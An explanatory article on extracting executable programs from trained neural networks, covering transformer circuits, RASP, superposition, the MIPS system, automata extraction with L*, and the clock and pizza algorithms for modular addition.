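# From small trained networks to large language models: can circuits be turned into programs automatically?

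## What it means to extract a program from a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an optimisation procedure runs the network on examples, measures the error of its outputs and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. People choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes the method that the trained network uses to sort a list or continue a sentence. The weights, which are stored as long tables of decimal numbers, encode whatever method it uses.

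Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such methods. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this work to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. Program extraction takes that comparison literally by deriving executable code, or an equally explicit algorithm, from a trained network's weights and activations (the intermediate values the network computes on a particular input). This goal is older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points to work from the 1990s that turned small recurrent networks into finite state automata. It is still unsettled how far automatic methods can go with transformers, the architecture of today's language models, and especially with the largest models.

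### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

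h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Components only add to the residual stream, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything earlier components have added. This is why researchers can speak of the contribution of a single head.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the stream. One set of matrices determines the weights, and another determines what information is averaged. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of values, the neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. A common choice of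 function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Roughly, as Barez and colleagues put it, attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts.

### Labels, circuits and programs

Researchers mean different things when they say they have explained part of a network. The field still has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes, so it helps to separate three products of analysis.

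A label describes what part of a network responds to. For example, a neuron may be active on the word "blue", or a direction in the activations may correlate with breakfast foods. People write these labels, though language models increasingly do so. Each label names a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that raising or suppressing the feature should change the related behaviour. Even a correct label doesn't specify how the network computes the feature or uses it afterwards.

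A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour. It shows which components matter and what feeds into what. A program is a procedure that anyone can run on a new input, including one longer than any the analyst looked at.

Copying a string shows the difference between a circuit and a program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small transformers to copy strings in which no token occurs twice. Given "c a t" and a separator, the network has to write "c a t" and then an end marker. In plain words, the program they extracted is this:

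1. At every position, note the token that comes immediately before.
2. Find the position whose note equals the current token, and output the token that stands there.
3. Straight after the separator, output the string's first token; when there is nothing left to output, write the end marker.

On "c a t", step 1 attaches the note "c" to the position of "a" and the note "a" to the position of "t". Once the network has written "c", step 2 finds the position with the note "c" and writes the letter there, "a". These lines work the same way for a string of any length.

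A circuit for the same behaviour has to link the final prediction to every earlier position, because the relevant pair of letters could lie anywhere in the string. These connections all do the same job, and a longer string needs more of them, which makes the graph bigger. The program replaces them all with one operation.

Automatic methods often ignore positions in the text, so that a head is either in the circuit everywhere or nowhere. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this in GPT-2 small. When a connection's importance was summed over positions, positive and negative effects partly cancelled. This changed 17.1 per cent of the top one per cent of connections, whereas ordinary variation between data samples changed 3.9 per cent. The paper proposes schemas, which give spans of text a role, so that "war" and "Black Plague"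 both count as the subject although they differ in length. A schema lets one circuit cover a family of sentences, but the sentences must share a layout, so this is only a partial step towards a program.

Both finding and checking circuits rely on ablation, which means replacing the activation of part of the network with zero or some other value to see what depends on it. Zero is arbitrary, and later layers may never have received it in training. An average over many inputs is usually safer, but *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how it can fail when activations lie on a circle, because their mean is the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling avoids this by inserting the activation from a different real input.

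Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation or program matches what the network computes. To measure it for a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the output with the full network's. For example, given the text "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the full network might score "Mary" four points above "John", and the circuit alone three points above. The circuit is 75 per cent faithful if we take the ratio of the two gaps, but it agrees completely if we check only whether the top token is the same, as Haklay and colleagues prefer. The score also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method. Small changes in method often gave the same circuit a significantly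 different score, so a faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

### Languages for the extracted program

The natural language for a program depends on the network. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and carries a hidden state forward: the new state is a fixed function of the old state and the current input, and the output is a function of the state. On discrete data, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, treat such a network as a finite state machine, a system with a fixed list of states and a table saying which state follows each input. A network that tracks whether it has met an odd number of 1s needs two states and a table of four entries:

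| Current state | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| even (0) | even | odd |
| odd (1) | odd | even |

The table is already a program. Symbolic regression, the search for the simplest formula that fits given inputs and outputs, shortens it to (state + input) mod 2. But a person or an algorithm must first decide what the states are. Each hidden state of a real network is a list of decimals, and these lists must fall into clear groups before a table is possible.

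Transformers have no such state to pass along, since they process all positions in parallel, and for some years they had no comparable abstraction. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. For each position, "select" marks which positions to use, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. Element-wise operations, which act on each position separately, correspond to the MLP. To reverse "hey", select matches each position with the one equally far from the other end, and aggregate copies the letter there, giving "yeh". If each position instead selects itself and everything before it, aggregate turns the values 10, 20, 30 into the running averages 10, 15, 20.

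A RASP program accepts an input of any length, as *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) notes, but it cannot contain a loop whose number of rounds depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and extraction has to do the reverse. Weiss and colleagues did not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, and they considered such a model impossible to write in any programming language. Huang and colleagues hope, more modestly, that language models contain readable sub-programs for individual algorithmic tasks.

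### Three features in two dimensions

Extracting a program would be easier if each neuron, or each coordinate of the residual stream, represented one thing. But Elhage and colleagues calculate that in a 50-layer transformer, the neurons before layer 25 outnumber the dimensions of the stream they communicate through by about a hundred to one. In superposition, a network stores more features than there are dimensions, so the features overlap.

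*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies superposition in a network small enough to calculate by hand. The network uses a matrix W to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions, then tries to recover it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is an adjustable offset. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. For example, feature A can have the direction (1, 0), B the direction (−0.5, 0.87) and C the direction (−0.5, −0.87), with b set to zero. The network stores an input as the sum of the directions of its active features. The dot product of this stored point with a feature's direction reads that feature back. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, and this −0.5 is called interference.

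| Active features | Stored point | Read-out of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, ReLU removes the interference and recovery is perfect. With two, each is recovered at half strength. With all three, the output is the same as for an empty input. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each is active independently one time in twenty, about 5 per cent of the non-empty inputs contain more than one feature. This rises to 57 per cent if each is active half the time. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the general rule that interference from a feature active alone grows in proportion to how common features are, while interference between features active together grows with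 the square of that frequency.

The triangle makes it hard to extract a program that is both readable and exact. Code that uses the two stored coordinates as its variables is unreadable, since the first coordinate is −0.5 for both B and C. Using A, B and C as the variables makes the code readable, but it then returns 1, 1, 0 where the network returns 0.5, 0.5, 0, and it can match the network exactly only by also reproducing the interference. In a large network each overlap can be small, because a space of many dimensions holds an enormous number of directions that are almost at right angles, but there are also many more overlaps. Researchers disagree about how common superposition is in real language models, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues called it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks.

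### Why code, and not only a description

People can run code on cases nobody has examined, edit one line and see what changes, and prove things about it. The best-known purpose of program extraction is to make such proofs possible. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed that powerful AI systems should consist of software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. They considered neural networks far too messy for such proofs, so they suggested letting networks do the learning, using automated interpretability to convert what the networks had learned into verified code, and deploying that code.

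The argument is that networks learn well because their error changes smoothly with the weights, so training always has a direction in which to improve. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training has found a good algorithm, though, ordinary software should be able to run it just as efficiently. As a benchmark for the conversion, Tegmark and Omohundro suggested training a network on lists sorted by a known algorithm such as Quicksort, then using only the network to recover whatever sorting method it has found.

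The idea that ordinary code could replace a powerful network without loss was a forecast in 2023, and it is hard to reconcile with the view of Weiss and colleagues that no programming language can express a strong language model. Verification also needs a specification, which extraction does not supply. The specification for sorting fits on one line, but nobody has written one for a helpful answer to a stranger's question.

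### Four tests of an extracted program

The easiest test is whether the program and the network give the same outputs on a sample of inputs. Huang and colleagues accept a program when it matches the network on at least 90 per cent of random inputs, where a match means the same prediction at every position that counts in training. Michaud and colleagues require a program to solve its task with 100 per cent accuracy. Under the first standard, a program can disagree with the network on up to one input in ten, which is a lot if it is meant to replace the network. If a program matches the network on all of a thousand random inputs, the rate of disagreement is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, so it does not cover inputs chosen by an adversary.

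Agreement on all inputs is a much stronger requirement. A computer can check all 1,024 strings of ten bits. There are 10²⁰ lists of twenty digits, which is too many to check, so showing agreement on all of them requires a mathematical proof about the network's weights. Agreement matters less if the code replaces the network, as Tegmark and Omohundro intended. A proof about the code is then enough, and a disagreement with the network may even be an improvement. If the network stays in use, a proof about the code applies to the network only where the two agree.

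Two programs can give identical outputs through different steps, as any two correct sorting algorithms do, so a further test compares internal steps. An interchange intervention takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the program implies. In the copying example, we can run the network on "a c t", save the notes "a" and "c" made at the second and third positions, and insert them while the network is copying "c a t". The note "c" now belongs to the position of "t", so after writing "c" the network should continue with "t" instead of "a". If it still writes "a", it is not using the notes as the program does. Causal scrubbing, a related technique, replaces every activation that should not matter under the hypothesis and checks whether the behaviour persists. In its full form it follows each path through the network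 separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical.

The remaining test is length: the program has to be short enough for a person to read, or at least for a verification tool to handle. Without this requirement, a script that carries out the network's own matrix multiplications would trivially pass the other tests, since it agrees with the network on every input and at every internal step, but it would explain nothing. Huang and colleagues measure length in lines of code. In their dialect of RASP, a single line may contain a whole matrix of learned numbers or an arbitrary function with no formula, so a five-line program can still take some work to understand.

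## Recurrent networks converted to Python: the MIPS system

MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) trains a small recurrent network on a task and converts the trained network into Python without anyone inspecting it. Michaud and colleagues built it as a modest first test of the conversion that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed. Tegmark co-wrote both papers. Recurrent networks are the natural place to start because their hidden state has a fixed size.

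### Finding a small network and tidying its weights

In MIPS, one small MLP, f, updates the hidden state, and another, g, computes the output from it. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, since a simpler network should make the learned algorithm easier to find.

Five numbers define the architecture: the size of the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and of g. The permitted ranges allow about 75 million combinations. MIPS ranks these by simplicity, treating depth as most important, then the size of the hidden state, then width. It moves through the ranking toward more complex architectures in growing steps, training five networks from different random starting weights at each stop, until one makes no errors on a test batch of 65,536 examples. It then uses binary search to look back through the ranking for a smaller network that also succeeds. The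 resulting size often makes sense for the task. For example, to output the number that came k steps earlier, the smallest network has k + 1 hidden values, one for each number it has to store.

Even so, the weights of the winning network usually look random. This is because many different sets of weights compute the same function. If we double every hidden value and halve the weights that read those values, the outputs stay the same. More generally, when f is linear, we can replace the hidden state h by Ah for any invertible matrix A, as long as we also change the weights:

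W → AWA⁻¹, V → AV, U → UA⁻¹.

Here W determines how the old state affects the new one, V determines how the input affects the new state, and U maps the state to the output. Training starts with random weights, so it ends at an arbitrary member of this family of equivalent networks.

MIPS applies five "normalisers" to put a network into a standard form. Whitening rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, only to make the next calculation more stable. MIPS then uses the Jordan normal form to choose A so that the hidden values influence one another as little as possible. A Toeplitz transformation uses the remaining freedom to simplify V, and a de-biasing step removes constant offsets that never reach later states. Quantisation rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer. Unlike the other four steps, rounding can slightly change what the network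 computes.

One task asks for the sum of the last five numbers. Without normalisers, MIPS produced a program whose variables start at values such as 198 and 483, and whose five update rules mix the variables with further constants. With normalisers, the program stores the newest number in the first variable, shifts each older number to the next variable, and outputs a + b + c + d + e. Both programs are correct, but only the second is readable. On some tasks, MIPS succeeded only with normalisers.

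### From hidden states to bits and integers

MIPS runs the network on its training examples and collects every hidden state that occurs. Each hidden state is a point in a space with one dimension per value. On tasks involving bits, the points tend to gather in tight clusters, with 2^b clusters for b bits. The clusters sometimes form the corners of a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and sometimes look more random. MIPS tries every way of assigning strings of b bits to the clusters and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program.

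On tasks involving integers, the hidden states often lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched and slanted. Suppose the hidden state is a single number and takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4 or 5. These values of k are the integers the network has encoded. The method works even though k = 3 never came up in the data.

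In several dimensions the formula becomes h = Ak + b, where k is a list of integers, the columns of A are the directions of the grid, and b is an offset. MIPS finds the grid from the volumes of the cells that the points span, since every such volume must be a multiple of the smallest cell's. Real hidden states are noisy, so the volumes have no exact common divisor, and MIPS treats small remainders as zero. It tries many thresholds for "small" and keeps the grid that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the integers and the leftover errors. If f is linear, MIPS can read the grid directions directly from the weights.

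Lattices let MIPS represent states without listing them all. If each input can take 100 values, the last seven inputs can take 10¹⁴ combinations, far too many for a table. MIPS solved the task of summing the last seven numbers with a program that has seven integer variables and one update rule for each.

Once the hidden states are bits or integers, f and g become look-up tables, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to shorten them to formulas. For bits, it can always write a formula that lists the cases in which the answer is 1. When the order of the bits doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on their sum and keeps the shorter one. For integers, it first tests whether the function is linear. If so, it uses ordinary regression and rounds the coefficients. Otherwise it searches by brute force through expressions of up to six symbols, built from operations such as negation, absolute value,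 multiplication and remainder, and accepts the first that fits 100 data points. MIPS then puts the formulas into a template that supplies the loop over the input.

### Binary addition, from four clusters to a proof

For binary addition, the network receives two ten-bit numbers, one pair of bits at a time, starting with the lowest digit. The smallest successful network has two hidden values. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 of its hidden states, they found four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits.

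There are 24 ways to label four clusters with 00, 01, 10 and 11. Every labelling gives a correct table, but most give longer formulas. In the labelling that MIPS chose, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column adds up to two or more. The table has 16 rows, since each of the four states can meet four pairs of input bits. The old output digit makes no difference to the next state, however, and only the sum of the old carry and the two input bits matters. This shrinks the table to four rows:

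| Old carry plus the two input bits | New output digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With clearer variable names, the two lines that MIPS found for the inside of the loop are:

```
output = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
carry  = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
```

The symbol ^ means "exclusive or", and a chain of them gives 1 when the sum of the bits is odd. To add 3 and 1, we write them with the lowest digit first, as 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0. The first column adds up to 2, so the output is 0 and the carry is 1. The second column, with the carry, also adds up to 2, so the output and carry are the same again. The third column contains only the carry, so the output is 1. The result is 0, 0, 1, which is 4. This algorithm, called a ripple-carry adder, is the addition method children learn at school, applied in base 2.

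Michaud and colleagues then verified the program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They translated the Python and added annotations by hand, including a statement of what the carry must equal at each step of the loop. Dafny proved that the program always gives the same result as Dafny's built-in addition for ten-bit numbers. The proof applies only to inputs of exactly ten bits, although the paper describes it as covering any binary numbers. There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could also have checked every pair, for the network as well as for the program. The proof is therefore most useful for showing that extracted code can go into a verification tool. Michaud and colleagues would like to automate the annotation.

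### What MIPS solved

The benchmark has 62 tasks, each of which maps one or two lists of 10 or 20 integers to a new list. MIPS solved 32 of them, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, solved 30. Both solved 19 of the tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. This comparison is now of historical interest. It was also unequal, because GPT-4 Turbo was given one example, with lists of ten numbers, and had three attempts to write a program, while MIPS could train its networks on millions of examples. Michaud and colleagues intended only to show that the two approaches can solve different tasks.

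They also removed any task that their networks did not learn with 100 per cent accuracy. The 32 successes out of 62 therefore measure how often extraction works when training has fully succeeded, and the success rate over all the tasks they tried would be lower.

In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues list which kind of regression should handle each task. Counting the results by that list shows where the successes lie:

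| Final step | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on integers | 18 | 17 |
| Boolean regression | 15 | 10 |
| Search for a nonlinear or other formula | 27 | 5 |
| No suitable step | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the solved tasks are thus linear ones, and many of these are close relatives, such as the sum of the last two, three, four, five, six or seven numbers. Outside the linear tasks, MIPS often solved the smallest member of a family and failed on the rest:

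| Family of tasks | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | base 2 | bases 3 to 7 |
| Running total modulo m | m = 3 | m = 4 to 8 |
| Parity of the last k bits | k = 2 and 3 | k = 4 |
| Sum of the last k numbers | k = 2 to 7 | none tested |

The networks had learned all of these tasks, so the failures occurred during extraction. Michaud and colleagues don't explain each failure, but they report the size of every network, and the sizes are not always close to what the task requires. A running total modulo 8 needs only eight states, which fit in three bits, but the smallest network their search found for it had 67 hidden values, compared with four for modulo 7.

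Michaud and colleagues report that many failures were near misses, and they describe two main ways in which extraction fails. In one, the hidden states are nearly discrete, but noise or nonlinearity puts a few wrong integers into the look-up table. This happened on the task of computing the absolute value of the current number minus the absolute value of the previous one. A person looking at the table could guess the formula despite the errors, but the brute-force search accepts only exact matches. They suggest extracting from a smaller range of inputs and then generalising. In the other, the network stores information as a continuous quantity, so there are no separate states to find. They attribute the failures on the majority tasks, which ask for the most frequent integer so far, to this, and suggest adding decimal variables to the extracted programs.

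### How the number of states grows

Even with perfectly clean clusters, parts of MIPS would not scale. The number of ways to label 2^b clusters is (2^b)!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 2^b. This is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 2 × 10¹³ for four. At a billion labellings per second, trying them all would take almost six hours for four bits. Five bits need a table of only 32 states, but there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to label them, and trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe. A cleverer search could avoid some of this, for example by using the geometry when the clusters form a parallelogram.

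Language is harder because the table itself becomes too large. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A table with one row for every ten-token sequence would have about 10⁴⁷ rows, and sentences are often longer than ten tokens.

A state machine can be much smaller than a list of its inputs, since many inputs may lead to the same state. The parity machine, for example, has two states for all 1,024 strings of ten bits. But a machine stays small only if most differences between inputs don't affect later outputs. If a later question may be about any word in a passage, a system that answers it correctly must be in a different state after each distinct passage, so the number of states grows about as fast as the number of passages.

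Transformers pose a further difficulty for a method like MIPS. For every token it has processed, a transformer keeps vectors in each layer that later attention heads can use. These vectors take the place of the hidden state, but their number grows with each token, so there is no single space in which to collect their values and look for clusters. Michaud and colleagues hope to extend the method to transformers and larger networks, but they tested neither.

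### Extracting automata without listing every state

Earlier researchers had also met the growth of states in recurrent networks, and their work shows one way to limit it. A 1996 method by Omlin and Giles divides each hidden value into equal intervals and treats every combination of intervals as a possible state. With only two intervals for each of 50 hidden values, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried this method on their own networks. After 1,000 seconds the extracted machines were still incomplete and often had more than 60,000 states, although a machine with ten states could recognise the languages the networks had learned.

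Their alternative starts with a small machine and adds states as needed. It uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown finite state machine from two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a particular string, and running the network gives the answer. L* groups prefixes that have given the same answers with every continuation tried so far, then proposes the smallest machine that fits those answers.

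An equivalence query checks whether the proposed machine is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which it is wrong. No practical test can settle this for a neural network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second, rougher machine, built by dividing the network's hidden space into a few regions. They explore both machines in parallel, and when the two disagree about a string, they check the network's output to see which is wrong. If it is the proposed machine, they return the string to L* as a counterexample; if it is the rough machine, they use a classifier to split the region responsible. After a coarse initial division, regions are added one at a time, and only when a specific input requires it.

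The method recovered the correct machine for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it found the exact target machine 36 times. Some of these networks had 500 hidden values per layer, but size made little difference. Like MIPS, though, the method depends on the network having learned something simple. One network classified simple email addresses perfectly on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The extracted machine then grew to 134 states, with accuracy close to chance, before the method ran out of time.

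MIPS does not search for counterexamples in this way. It uses only hidden states that occur in its data, and it tests whether the finished program solves the task. L* compares its machine with the network on strings that nobody chose in advance, so it can find inputs on which the network is wrong. But L* returns only a table of states, so a task that requires a running total would need a separate state for every possible total. MIPS can express such a task in one line because its programs use integer variables. Neither method proves that the result agrees with the network on all inputs.

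### Automata from transformers

Two groups have since applied L* to small transformers. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, argued that transformers have no step-by-step state, so they trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer's answers and final internal vector, then extracted a machine from the recurrent network. On eight of 16 formal languages, the extracted machine agreed with the transformer on every string in the evaluation. Agreement was only 69 to 76 per cent on four of the five languages that the transformers had failed to learn.

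One of those four languages consists of the binary numbers divisible by three. Three states are enough to recognise it, but the extracted machine had around 30. Zhang and colleagues take the size of such machines as evidence that the transformer had memorised sequences instead of learning a rule. But the imitator had matched the transformer on only 65 per cent of these strings, so some of the extra states may come from the imitation.

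Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider the imitator unnecessary. They point out that a transformer which recognises such a language must compute the state each string leads to, even though it doesn't update that state token by token. So they applied L* directly to one-layer transformers, using the activations just before the output in place of a hidden state. They trained three transformers on each of seven languages, and for five of the languages the method recovered the exact target machine all three times.

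Their results also show that an extracted machine can look correct without matching the transformer it came from. On parity, the method returned the exact two-state machine in two of three runs. But the transformers had learned parity only for short strings, and made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. At the end of 100-symbol strings, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers about half the time, no better than guessing. The search had evidently ended before it reached the lengths at which the transformers failed. In another experiment, the extraction was more informative than an accuracy score. Transformers trained only on valid strings did badly on invalid ones, and for two languages the extracted machines reproduced their predictions perfectly. The machines had no state for strings that had already broken the rules, and the training data had included no such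 strings.

All these transformers read languages with very few symbols. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, examine in theory what a vocabulary of tokens would require. They show that a single attention step can be computed as a recurrent network would, by keeping one running total of the attention weights and another of the weighted information. These totals are specific to the position doing the attending. The next position weights the earlier tokens differently and has to recompute them from the stored record, so the construction doesn't give a transformer a fixed-size state.

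To get an automaton, Agarwal and colleagues then fill a matrix with the model's output for every possible beginning of a string combined with every possible ending. The matrix grows exponentially with the length of these beginnings and endings. With GPT-2's vocabulary, combining every two-token beginning with every two-token ending would already take about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues call this growth a fundamental bottleneck and have not tried the method on a real transformer.

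Clustering a transformer's activations directly, as MIPS does with hidden states, can also fail when the task has only four states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process that moves at random between four hidden states and emits a visible symbol from each. All the models predicted almost as well as possible. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the state, four clusters of activations recovered the process's transition table fairly well, with an error of 0.114 compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. But an untrained transformer scored 0.120, so the clusters mostly reflected the input rather than the effects of training. When the symbols gave only weak evidence, the error rose to 0.360, about the same as for shuffled labels. An ideal predictor then computes a probability for each of the four states, and these probabilities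 vary continuously.

*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats automata as a precedent for how language models might reuse states, but describes the models' own states as continuous and distributed. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) still builds compact state machines in milliseconds from records of the steps that language-model agents take, and uses them to predict failures. These machines summarise behaviour without using the weights, so they don't show how the model chooses its next step. *Weights to Code* (2026) does use the weights, but it extracts programs from a specially designed Discrete Transformer.

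## Modular addition and finding a maximum: rival algorithms and the cost of proof

MIPS could not extract the algorithm from recurrent networks that had learned to keep a running total modulo 4 to 8. A year earlier, researchers had worked out by hand how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17.

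Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but failed on the rest, and it took about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all of those right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained network to find out what had changed.

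### Adding numbers as angles

The network places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w is k/113 of a full turn, and the vector for a contains the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns to its angle, which leaves the cosine and sine unchanged, so multiples of 113 make no difference to the answer.

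At frequency 14, w is 44.6 degrees. After dropping full turns, 50 lies at 70.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees. The attention and MLP layers combine their cosines and sines according to two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) = 0.79

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb) = 0.94 × 0.85 + 0.34 × (−0.53) = 0.62

These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 lies. The last matrices in the network then give every candidate answer c a score:

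cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 for c = 17 and lower for every other number, but sometimes only slightly. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost one full turn, so 9 and 25, each eight away from 17, both score 0.998. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the total would be 5 for 17 but only 1.4 for 25.

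Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing parts of the network with the formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Substituting the formula for all 433 raised the network's error measure by 3 per cent and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five improved it. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the output scores.

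People had to decide what to fit before standard numerical routines could do the fitting. Tom Lieberum noticed that the values inside such a network were periodic, and Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm from the weights. The paper says this took a lot of manual effort and that larger models seem to need automated methods.

How clear a network's algorithm looks depends heavily on the mathematical tool used to analyse it. Nanda and colleagues studied modular addition with the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, and found only a few frequencies. Under the same transform, networks that multiply modulo a prime looked much messier and seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they looked messy because the transform was suited to addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their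 product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying therefore means adding exponents, and a transform based on exponents also finds only a few frequencies. A fully automatic extractor would have to find the right transform for a task that nobody had yet analysed.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the method above, which they call the clock. The clock has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, and attention can do this because it multiplies information by weights that depend on the input. In some transformers, they fixed the attention weights so that both numbers always counted equally. Attention could then only add the two numbers' vectors, and the network learned a method they call the pizza.

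A clock face shows how the pizza algorithm works. The pairs 12 and 1, 5 and 8, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 modulo 12. The straight lines joining the numbers in each pair have their midpoints on a single line through the centre of the face, which passes halfway between 12 and 1. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on another line, 15 degrees further round. The network averages the two numbers' vectors to get the midpoint, then works out which line it is on. That takes only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

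This method has a weak spot. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre although their sums differ. No two numbers are exactly opposite when there are 59 of them, but some pairs come close. In the formula for the pizza's scores, this appears as an extra factor that shrinks towards zero for such pairs:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

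The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three and 100 per cent with all six.

Because of the extra factor, a program can also tell the two methods apart by measuring how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the two inputs. When Zhong and colleagues gradually moved from fixed to ordinary attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock, with some falling in between. But people had to discover both algorithms before a program could sort networks into them. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for later study.

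The clock and pizza algorithms are also less distinct than their names suggest. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a network with fixed attention and found that its final scores fit the clock's formula better than the pizza's (R² of 0.98 versus 0.86). Most of the network's neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which makes up for the pizza's weakness on nearly opposite pairs.

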